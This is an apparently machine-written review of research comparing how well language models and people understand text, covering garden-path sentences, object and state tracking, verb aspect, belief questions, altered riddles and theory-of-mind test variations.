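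Goldberg and colleagues think the test is more natural when people can't reread the text. People usually read a sentence once and in order, and research on reading suggests that they go back mainly when they have failed to understand something. If participants can see the text and the question together, they can search for the right names, which is closer to solving a puzzle than to ordinary comprehension. Rakshit and colleagues accept that a model has access to the whole text when it answers, but they still prefer the comparison without rereading because some models' predictions correlate with how long people spend on each word when they can't look back. But reading times measure how hard each word is to process, and the correlation doesn't mean that a model has lost access to any of the text by the time it answers.

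Two of Dentella's co-authors have since responded in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025). Leivada and colleagues say that a ban on rereading gives models a "possibly unfair advantage", because people's memory of a text fades but a model's access to it does not. They add that making the test harder for people doesn't show that the models have the knowledge in question.

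They are right on both points. When people could also reread the text, they beat every model in the original study, though they beat GPT-4 by only about four points. The conditions still differ, because a person rereads the text with the question in mind, while a standard language model processes the text before it reaches the question and can only use the results. But o1-mini and GPT-5 beat the average participant in both versions of the test, so the case for the newer models doesn't depend on whether people could reread.

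### Later tests by the first group

The two sides had already argued about whether models can judge grammar. In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella accused Hu and her co-authors of applying different standards to people and models. Leivada and colleagues then tested probability read-outs in 2025. They gave eight open models sentences about John craving a glass of "cold water", and changed the ending to the ungrammatical "water cold" or the absurd "cold laptops". All eight assigned lower probabilities to the absurd endings than to the ungrammatical ones. A low probability therefore can't by itself show that a model has recognised bad grammar. This problem matters less for the Llama 2 result, which comes from comparing two possible answers to the same question.

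The group has also translated its comprehension test. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave the test in 12 languages to three models and to 40 native speakers of each language. The table shows their estimates of accuracy in four of the languages.

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
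| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

People did significantly better than the models in every case except GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian, where the difference was too small to be significant. These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that models cannot combine grammar with meaning, because GPT-4o would need to do that in Spanish too. They fit better with an ability that depends heavily on the language and wording of the question. Moskvina and colleagues did not test o1-mini or GPT-5, so their results do not contradict the perfect scores.

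In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models, including GPT-5, and 313 people on sentences with "if". For example, Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and Paul doesn't mow it. People tend to infer that he didn't get the money, although this doesn't strictly follow, because Mary never said what happens if he doesn't mow. Some models applied the logical rule perfectly and never drew this inference, while others interpreted every kind of "if" sentence the same way. Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle literal meaning accurately but fail to add the inferences that people do.

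A model loses marks in this experiment for sticking to the literal text, whereas in the 2024 test a model lost marks for going beyond it and assuming that Mary got a kiss in return. The two answer keys are compatible if the aim is to find out whether models answer as most people do. But a model can fail such a test without misreading anything, so its score is a poor measure of comprehension.

### Sentences that mislead people

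Both groups used the 40 questions to compare overall scores. *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2026) instead examines whether models have trouble with the same sentences as people. It uses seven types of sentence that psychologists already knew to be difficult, including four types of garden-path sentence.

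A garden-path sentence leads readers to misinterpret it before they reach the end. In "The chef hired last month worked overtime", most readers at first think the chef did the hiring. When they reach "worked", they have to go back and work out that somebody hired the chef. The other three types are difficult for other reasons. Nested clauses make readers keep several unfinished statements in mind. Similar nouns, such as two occupations, are easy to mix up. Depth-charge sentences contain so many negative elements that readers tend to replace the literal meaning with a sensible one. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that people can ignore every head injury, however trivial, but readers tend to take it as advice not to ignore any.

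| Type | Example | Question and expected answer | People | GPT-5, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path (object or subject) | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? No | 13.3% | 32% |
| Garden path (noun or verb) | The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? No | 18.5% | 45% |
| Garden path (object or clause) | The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? No | 29.7% | 45% |
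| Garden path (shortened clause) | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? No | 41.7% | 65% |
| Depth charge | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? Yes | 28.0% | 83% |
| Nested clauses | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? The teacher | 32.3% | 98% |
| Similar nouns | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? No | 36.9% | 100% |

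People saw the sentence one word at a time, at two words a second, and then had five seconds to answer. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Each person answered only one experimental question, so nobody could get used to the task. Ten people saw each combination of sentence and question, and average accuracy was 28.3%. Speed alone doesn't explain this low score. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, people saw sentences in the same way and got 95.4% of simple questions right, such as whether the deer ran into the woods.

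The 31 models were given the whole sentence, the question and some solved examples of other kinds. The human scores therefore can't settle whether people or models understand such sentences better, for the reason Leivada and colleagues gave. The scores are more useful for finding out which sentences cause trouble. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the other three types. The best model at low effort was OpenAI's o3, with 74.5% across all seven types.

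Scores on two of the garden-path types are low partly because of how the answers were scored. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier paper that the accurate answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "Not necessarily", but they count "yes" as wrong. The man was hunting and there was a deer, but the sentence doesn't specify what he was hunting. When they reordered such sentences to remove the garden path, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", people still got only 19.8% right. GPT-5 scored 27% on the reordered sentences, slightly lower than on the garden-path versions. The policeman sentence has a similar flaw, since someone who sees that the lights are off has arguably seen the lights. GPT-5 scored only 53% on it even when the word "that" was added to remove the garden path.

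The other two types are much better evidence of misreading. GPT-5 scored 98% on plain versions such as "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime" and 65% on the garden-path versions. For the sentences about the housing complex, changing "houses" to "housed" raised its score from 45% to 80%. Each plain version has the same meaning and question as its garden-path version, so the gap of over 30 points must come from sentence structure.

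High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's overall score to 88.9%. Almost all of the improvement was on garden-path sentences. The largest gain, 55 points, was on sentences like the one about the deer. Those sentences leave the answer open, so GPT-5 may have become stricter about treating unstated facts as false rather than better at working out the grammar. The gains on the chef and housing sentences, 29 and 36 points, are easier to attribute to better reading.

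Reasoning did not help every model. Qwen3 32B scored 18 points higher on average with its thinking mode on, but the smallest Qwen3 model scored 26 points lower. Qwen3 8B improved on nested clauses and similar nouns but got worse on two of the four garden-path types. The researchers ran each question eight times without thinking but only once with it (or at high effort, for OpenAI's models), so small differences may be due to chance.

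Larger models also tended to have difficulty with the same types of sentence as people. OpenAI's o4-mini matched people most closely, with a correlation of 0.93 between its ranking of the seven types and the human ranking. Models of middling ability were usually the ones that, like people, did worse on a difficult sentence than on its plain version, while the weakest models failed both versions and the strongest often passed both.

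Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that memory explains why garden-path sentences are harder for strong models than the other types. Nested clauses and similar nouns strain human working memory, but a model can keep much more text available. A garden-path sentence requires little memory, but the reader has to discard an interpretation that has already formed, and more memory doesn't help with that. The researchers haven't tested this idea, and it doesn't fit all of their results. Llama 3.2 11B did at least as well on garden-path sentences as on the others, and GPT-5 did just as poorly on the deer sentence when the word order didn't suggest a false interpretation.

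## How well do models follow who is where, and when things happen?

A reader can understand every sentence of a story and still lose track of where things are, because a later event may undo what an earlier sentence established. Researchers usually test this with stories in which characters move objects. Fewer have tested whether models notice that an event is still going on, or keep track of which characters saw it.

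### Objects in boxes

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) gave models descriptions of objects in boxes, followed by a series of changes. In one example, Box 1 contains a book, Box 2 an apple and Box 4 a brain. The instructions are then to move the book into Box 2, put a bell into Box 4, and move the bell and the brain into Box 5. The model has to complete the sentence "Box 2 contains", and the right answer is the apple and the book. The actual test had seven boxes and up to 12 instructions.

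Kim and Schuster designed the test after re-examining an earlier result. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues had trained a probe to read the contents of beakers from a model's internal activity, and it was right about 75% of the time. Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of these cases were trivial, because the beaker had never changed or had ended up empty, which could be inferred from a single instruction to drain it. On the other cases, the probe was right 3.1% of the time.

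On the boxes, GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents, even after objects had moved. GPT-3.5 did better, still listing a box's contents correctly more than 25% of the time after seven changes to that box. The GPT-3.5 models had learned from computer code as well as ordinary text, and Kim and Schuster suggested that models learn tracking from code because programs constantly change the values of variables. A follow-up, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), extended the test to open models. The smallest model that tracked objects robustly had 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and very extensive training on code.

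Researchers have long since moved on from these models. Even in 2023, the results didn't show that a model needs training on code to track objects, because T5, an older model trained mainly on text, became nearly perfect at the box task after training on it. Kim and Schuster also didn't test people for comparison. They doubted that anyone could remember the contents of seven boxes, though they had no trouble themselves when they could look back at the text.

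### Stories about tidying a room

In August 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron argued that the boxes resemble a puzzle more than a story. They wrote a program that fills templates with names, objects and places to make short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Mia puts a pen into a small box. She then moves a coin from a drawer to a basket, finds a wallet in the basket, and puts the wallet into the box. The question is where the coin is. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

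Forty-eight native English speakers took the first four levels. They had up to 40 seconds to read each story and then 15 seconds to read the question and answer it. Their accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth when they had to name the place themselves, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose between two options. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open models from 2024, were nearly perfect at every level.

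The time limits make this a poor measure of how well people can understand such stories. The reading limit was fairly generous, since Mia's story has fewer than 60 words and most adults could read it twice in 40 seconds. Having to answer from memory was probably the greater handicap. Some errors also look like lapses of attention. People got about one in eight first-level questions wrong, even though these only ask things like where a book is after Dora puts it into a basket. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which removed seven people from the open questions and five from the others. The averages would have been lower without these exclusions.

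Drożdż and Heilbron attribute the decline in human accuracy to the complexity of the stories, not their length. They point out that accuracy didn't differ significantly between questions about objects from early in the story and those from late in it. This counts against the idea that people simply remembered the most recent object. But the complex stories were also longer, and the experiment didn't include long, simple ones for comparison.

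The main test for smaller models compared the probability they gave to a continuation in which Mia later takes the coin from the basket with the probability they gave to one in which she takes it from somewhere else. Scores for Pythia, a family of open models, rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter version did about as well as people choosing between two options, who averaged 79.3%. That version is less than a tenth the size of the smallest model that had reliably tracked the boxes.

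A model might get some answers right without following the story, for example by guessing that keys are in a box because keys often go in boxes. To check for this, the researchers replaced the objects with nonsense words such as "pothlard", or with improbable things such as a squid, a volcano or justice. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of accuracy on the original stories. The models gave the altered stories vastly lower probabilities, which shows that they detected the change.

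These controls rule out guesses based on the object, but two other shortcuts remain. In three of the 11 sample items for the read-out, the wrong continuation names a place that the story never mentions, so a model could reject it by preferring words from the story. If the whole test is like the samples, a model that used only this clue and otherwise guessed would score about 64%. That score is too low to explain the result at 410 million parameters, though the clue may have raised the scores somewhat.

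The other shortcut is that, in every sample story, the last sentence to mention an object gives its final place, so a model can answer from that sentence alone. A model asked to list what is in Box 2, by contrast, has to combine several sentences and leave out anything that has been removed. This difference may explain small models' success on the new test at least as well as the test's more natural style does.

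Ruth's cake moves because Anton carries the tin it is in. Neither test has a case quite like this, but Kim and Schuster came close with an instruction to move the contents of one box to another without naming the contents. GPT-3.5 could follow this instruction at first, but its advantage over guessing shrank quickly as the changes accumulated.

Drożdż and Heilbron also explain why instruction tuning improved OLMo 2's answers but not its read-outs. They say the base models had already learned to track objects by predicting text, and tuning taught them to express this in their answers. Tuning did this less well for the 13-billion-parameter model, which then named the right place 65.6% of the time, than for the 32-billion-parameter model, which did so 93.5% of the time.

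Drożdż and Heilbron tested the models only on the locations of objects, and they don't claim that the models generally understand stories as well as people do. They also can't settle whether training on code matters, because Pythia and OLMo 2 were both trained on some.

### Do models keep a running picture?

A correct answer about the coin doesn't show whether the model updated a picture of the room as it read. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a picture in open models working on the boxes. They trained probes on the internal activity of CodeLlama 13B just before it listed a box's contents. Probes that predicted whether an object was in that box were right nearly 90% of the time, but those that predicted which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time.

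Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect the relevant facts once the question makes clear which box matters, rather than updating the state of every box as they read. The probes could have missed information stored in a more complicated form, but the researchers also found a weakness that fits their account. When an object leaves a box, the models mark it as removed without properly recording which box it left. This causes no errors in the original test, where every object is different, so the researchers wrote new items in which it should.

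| New item | Object wrongly left out: CodeLlama 13B | Object wrongly left out: Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the one in Box 0 is taken out. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| A peach leaves Box 1 and then goes into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |
| The instruction is to remove a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |

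The hat example is the weakest evidence, because a person might also assume that the instruction named the wrong box and the hat is gone. The pill example involves no such confusion, and the larger model still left out the remaining pill in more than a quarter of cases. A vignette in which two characters each have a key and one loses hers has a similar structure.

Even much newer models have trouble with long sequences of changes. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's failures came from reaching the output length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state instead of its history, so the difficulty lay in following the changes.

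In simpler tests of repeated updates, models usually erred by giving out-of-date facts. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, gave an earlier value of the right item in 331 of its 333 wrong answers. It also returned old values more often when the text repeated one near the question, even though the text marked that value as out of date. GPT-4o didn't make this error in the same test.

Few vignettes contain more than a handful of changes, and models can track more if they write down intermediate states. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B kept track this way, while GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3 8B lost track after a certain number of updates. One of Guo and colleagues' smaller experiments is closer to a story that tells events out of order. Some operations in the log took effect only when a later line confirmed them, so the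 order of the lines differed from the order of the changes. Opus answered 12 of 17 questions correctly on these logs and 16 of 17 when each line stated its effect immediately.

### "Was crossing" and "crossed"

Stories also convey time through verb forms. "Nadia crossed the road" means that she reached the other side, but "Nadia was crossing the road" does not, since she might have turned back. Linguists call this a difference in grammatical aspect. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that someone who was building a house did not necessarily build one. The difference matters for events with a natural endpoint. Running has none, so anyone who was running did run.

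*How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice the difference. The study used 16 stories from earlier research on people, each in two versions that differ only in the form of one verb. The seven models were GPT-4o and two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, all since replaced by newer ones. The researchers used 30 variations of the prompt's wording and layout so that the results wouldn't depend on a single version.

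In the first experiment, models had to say whether a short phrase was true of the story. They could answer "true", "false", "both" or "can't decide".

| Event in the story | Phrase | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran downstairs | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran downstairs | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running downstairs | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
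| Lena was running downstairs | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models often treated Lena's run as finished whichever verb form they saw. The answer key is questionable, though, because "was running downstairs" doesn't establish whether Lena arrived, so "can't decide" is a defensible answer to both of the last two questions. But most of the errors weren't of this kind, because the models answered "both" or "can't decide" in only 9% of all responses. Even if all of those were answers to the question in the last row, nearly half of the answers to that question would still be "false", which implies that Lena had arrived.

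The models still did poorly on the unfinished version when the team gave them only the sentence about Lena, without the story. Some improved and others got worse, so unfamiliar storytelling doesn't explain the problem.

The second experiment used an existing test of what people have in mind. Someone who is still thinking about a character washing dishes is more likely to complete "DI _ _ _ _" as "DISHES". People tend to keep unfinished events in mind for longer, and de Langis and colleagues tested whether models do something similar. On average, the models supplied the word from the story 33% less often when the puzzle came at the end than when it came just after the event.

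This is weak evidence about comprehension. The whole story is still in the model's input, so a different word choice doesn't mean the model has lost track of the event. The researchers also advise caution. The results are hard to interpret, too. The main text describes a rough match with people just after the event, but the statistical appendix gives a higher overall rate for finished events (49%) than for unfinished ones (41%), the opposite of the human pattern.

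The third experiment tested judgments about causes. In one story, Rob is on kitchen duty while Alisha waters the plants and arranges flowers in a vase. Later there is a loud noise, and the question is what caused it. People are more likely to blame the dishes if Rob "was washing" them than if he "washed" them, because he may still be at the sink. The models' answers shifted in the same direction, and the larger models came closer to people, but most models blamed the dishes less often than people did. The cause of the noise is never given in the story, so a model that blames the vase has not misread it.

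De Langis and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on typical patterns. Stories usually describe events with an endpoint as finished, and the models did well on those. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiments included no events that stories typically describe as ongoing, which would have been a useful comparison. The evidence that models are inconsistent is stronger. Llama 3.1 70B was among the closest to people in the experiment on causes but not in the others, and no model resembled people in all of them.

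### What happened and what characters know

A story can also require readers to track who saw each event. Getachew and Saparov compared the two skills using StorySim, the program that generated their random stories. The comparison used 100 stories, each with 100 events, such as Alice entering a room. When a character leaves a room, the others in it see where that character goes next, but they see nothing that happens in other rooms.

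Suppose Bob and Charlie are with Alice and see her leave for another room. Charlie later meets her somewhere else, but Bob doesn't know this. The belief question is where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. The event question is where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Both have the same answer, but only the belief question requires the model to work out what somebody knows.

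GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models all did far worse on belief questions than on event questions. GPT-5.4 answered 81 of the 100 event questions correctly. On the belief questions, it differed from GPT-4 by only 9 percentage points, though the two were released years apart. When the researchers replaced the people with objects that somebody moves, the GPT and Qwen models did about as well on events as they had with people, so the human characters weren't what made the questions difficult.

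The comparison makes the gap look more general than it is. The belief question concerns one person's belief about another person's belief, which is harder than asking where Ruth thinks her cake is. The event questions are also ambiguous, because characters may meet more than once and the question doesn't specify which meeting. GPT-5.4 got 19 event questions wrong but answered the matching belief question correctly for 10 of them. Guessing among six places would produce only about three correct answers, so in some of these stories the model had probably found the relevant event but misunderstood the event question.

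Getachew and Saparov also examined the errors that GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made on belief questions. They found no significant evidence that models tended to name the missing character's real location, as they had suspected models would because that move came last. When models named a wrong location, it was most often the place where the characters first met. In many failures, the model named no location. GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, and R1 often ran out of space while trying to reconstruct the story. Of the models tested, o3-mini did best on questions about one character's belief but worst on questions about a belief about a belief.

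The researchers also tested whether models can infer a character's goal. In a sample story, Frank goes from one room to the hallway and then to another room, and Bob makes each move shortly after him. The question is whom Bob is trying to follow. The story never states Bob's goal, so the model has to find the pattern among the other characters' moves. Every model they tested, including GPT-5.4 and o3-mini, scored lower on these questions than on questions about beliefs or about what characters like.

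### Which parts of the situation model are secure?

Models seem to track location reliably in stories of a few sentences that state each move outright. Open models from 2024 could already do this almost perfectly, even with unfamiliar objects. Models are less reliable when two objects share a name, when they have to infer a move, or when there are hundreds of changes.

How well models follow the timing of events is less certain. The models that took Lena's run as finished are old, so their results don't establish how current models would do. None of these experiments used an ordinary story told out of order, as when Anton eats the cake after carrying the tin to the pantry, so a model that scores well on moving objects may still get that sequence wrong. In the spring of 2026, models were still clearly weak at tracking beliefs about other people's beliefs, at least in very long stories. They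 also seem unreliable at recognizing intentions, at least when they have to infer them from a character's movements. These studies offer little evidence of how well models understand causes, because the one experiment on them had no correct answer.

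## What happens when a story resembles a famous one?

A story about a coin and a basket has no well-known answer for a model to repeat, but some stories do, and models can make a different mistake on them. An old riddle asks how a cowboy can ride in on Friday, spend three days in town and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, since Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse has made a familiar-version error, meaning it answered the well-known version of a story or puzzle instead of the altered one it was given.

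People make a similar mistake when they answer the Moses question as if it had named Noah. But a model's training data probably contains far more riddles, with their solutions, than most people ever hear, so the model has a larger number of familiar versions to confuse with the text it is given.

### Thirty riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 30 riddles from the internet with a few words changed in each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, you must choose between three doors, which lead to a fire, an assassin and a lion that has not eaten in three years. The lion's door is the safest, because the lion must have starved. In the altered version, the lion has not eaten in three days, and the first door leads to an empty room instead of a fire.

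Nine models each answered all 60 items ten times, giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers, and its marks closely matched those of a person who marked 240 of them. The researchers also gave each of 100 adults three real and three altered riddles, on paper and with no time limit.

The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. Trick answers made up 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles. The table gives each model's accuracy and the share of the real riddles it could recite almost word for word in a separate test.

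| Model | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 74% | 51% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 46% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78% | 39% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better on the altered riddles than any other model. Without Gemini, the average falls to 46%. The gap between Gemini and Claude Opus is even wider, at 91% to 30%, in the researchers' statistical estimates, which allow for differences between riddles.

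Fascendini and colleagues report that written reasoning was off throughout, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen and otherwise left the models on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro did some reasoning by default, that might explain its lead. In any case, the results show how models do when they answer more or less at once, and they may do better with room to work through the problem.

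The wording of the questions probably contributed to the errors. Nine of the altered riddles still include the question "How is this possible?" or something very close to it, and seven more include "What am I?" Asking how something is possible implies that it seems impossible, which gives a reader some reason to look for a trick. But people who saw the same wording gave trick answers to only 11.6% of the altered riddles, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

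But few of the people knew the riddles, which is another way they differed from the models. The researchers excluded answers from participants who had already heard the riddle, which removed only eight of 600 answers. Someone who has never heard a riddle can't mistake a new version for the old one. The study therefore shows that models make this error more often than people who are new to the riddles. It doesn't show how often people who know the riddles well would make it.

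Some trick answers are also compatible with the text. The cowboy in the actual test arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. His horse doesn't need to be named Sunday, but it could be, and the main scoring counts that answer as correct. The scoring is stricter for a riddle in which two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, and the answer key requires four people. But three people could have one fish each with one left over, so the familiar answer still works. A few doubtful keys can't explain the 34-point gap between the models' two scores, though, because it amounts to about ten of the 30 riddles.

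### Memory and the pull of frequent text

The figures for recitation come from a test of whether the models had memorised the real riddles. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. All nine models could complete "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo. There were other riddles that none of the models could complete.

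The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle but the less likely it was to solve an altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall raised the odds of a correct answer by 43% on the real riddle and lowered them by 24% on the altered one. That 24% reduction in odds would lower a 50% chance of success to 43%. The effect is modest, but if good recall were only a sign of a capable model, it should have gone with better performance on both versions.

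McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, had already explained why memory might do this. Models learn to predict likely text, so they should lean towards answers that are common in general, even when a question has only one right answer. The argument uses Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability. Applied to the cowboy who leaves on Monday, it gives the following comparison between the plain answer and the one about the horse:

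P(plain | riddle) / P(horse | riddle) = [P(riddle | plain) / P(riddle | horse)] × [P(plain) / P(horse)]

The first bracket on the right measures how much better the plain answer fits the words of the riddle. The second compares how common the two answers are, regardless of the riddle. Suppose the horse answer is 20 times as common as the plain one. If the model's reading of "Monday" makes the plain answer fit five times as well, the horse answer is still four times as probable. If the plain answer fits 100 times as well, it becomes five times as probable as the horse answer. How common the answers are would not affect a model that was certain about the fit, but McCoy and colleagues argue that models are rarely certain.

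McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, all since replaced, on tasks where frequency should not matter. One task was decoding a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the messages that were likely sentences and 13% of those that were unlikely. One message contained the odd phrase "their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 changed "chanted" to "changed". Given a much rarer cipher, which it could hardly decode, it once produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech instead of the message. The researchers conclude that uncommon answers are harder for models, not that models can't give them.

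For these tests, they used a separate model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely a sentence was. The recitation test is more direct because it measures how much of each riddle each model has retained. It also shows that the same memory can help with one version of a text and hurt with another, as their account predicts.

The number of riddles a model can recite doesn't determine how many altered ones it solves, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could each recite 43% of the riddles, yet Gemini solved more than twice as many of the altered ones. In terms of the formula, the familiar answer may have had about the same weight in both models, while the changed words had more weight in Gemini. Qwen could recite only one riddle but still missed half of the altered ones. It may have memorized solutions without the exact wording, since it closely paraphrased many riddles. It may also have learned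 to answer any question that sounds like a riddle as if it contained a trick.

If so, one could defend Qwen's errors as sensible guesses, since questions that sound like riddles nearly always do have a trick. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whatever we call this behaviour, the models fail to check whether the question requires a trick answer. This overstates their result, because the models gave trick answers to 82.7% of the real riddles but 49.7% of the altered ones, so they often did respond to the change. The defence isn't convincing either, because a reader who expects a trick can still notice that three days is too short for a lion to starve.

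### Belief stories with one detail changed

Researchers had run into the same problem three years earlier with false-belief tests, which are also famous. In one kind, like the story of Ruth's cake, somebody moves an object while its owner is away. In another, from 1987, a container holds something unexpected. For example, a child learns that a crayon box contains sweets and then has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find, and the right answer is crayons.

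In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave written versions of both tests to language models and reported that the best of them, GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-old children. In one vignette, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

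In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed story details in ways that should have changed the answer. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and know.) In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away.

| Change to the story | Original answer | Probability GPT-3.5 still gave it |
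|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes her | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | First container | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | First container | 97% |
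| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | First container | 97% |
| The question is what Mark thinks, though he moved the cat | First container | 99% |

GPT-3.5 wasn't even consistent about the transparent bag. When the text continued "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", it gave "popcorn" a 58% probability. An accidental extra space earlier in the story made "chocolate" the more likely word.

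Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the successes. If a machine correctly answered 100 questions such as 3 × 7 but failed completely at 213 × 261, nobody would call it more than 99% successful at multiplication, because the one failure suggests it has memorised a table. He adds that even a model that passed every version might lack a theory of mind, since people also judge a mind by the process that produces its behaviour. This second argument concerns understanding in the model-based sense. It doesn't affect whether a model answers questions about beliefs correctly, which is what an experimenter usually needs to know.

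### No grasp of minds, or a missed inference?

A model can get the transparent bag story wrong for two reasons. It may have no grasp of what other people know and repeat the usual ending of this kind of story. Or it may be able to work out beliefs but miss the everyday inference that a person who looks at a transparent bag will recognise what is in it.

These explanations predict different results. If the model only repeats the usual ending, stating the missing inference in the story should make little difference, because the story would still look just as much like the classic test. The model should also fail on every kind of altered version. If the model merely misses the inference, stating it should correct the answer, and the model should have no trouble with altered versions that don't require that inference.

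In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested how models respond when a story is made more explicit. They used 14 stories about mislabelled transparent containers. In one, Anna finds ice cream in a container labelled "jam" and is delighted. The models had to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Each model answered each version of a story 20 times.

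| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |
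| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

With two options, guessing would score 50%, so a score of 20% means the models strongly preferred the word on the label. GPT-4 improved to 90% when the story stated that Anna recognised the contents. The two versions above this one in the table test other explanations for the gain. One adds a sentence of the same length about the label, and the other mentions Anna's thoughts without saying that she knows what is in the container. Both scored higher than the original wording but well below 90%, so length and the mention of a mental state may account for some of the gain.

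GPT-4 evidently wasn't just repeating the ending of the classic story, since the version it got right resembles that story as much as the version it got wrong. Telling the models that anyone could see inside the bag made no difference, so the table doesn't support Keller and Eisenmann's suggestion that models struggle here because they have never seen a transparent bag. The models didn't infer that someone who looked at something would know what it was.

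That step seems to be both an everyday inference and part of understanding minds, and Pi and colleagues say that a reader with a robust theory of mind should be able to make it. Their result therefore narrows down the failure but doesn't show that the model's grasp of other minds was sound. They also note that people did fairly poorly on the transparent version in an earlier study, so the change may be less trivial than it looks.

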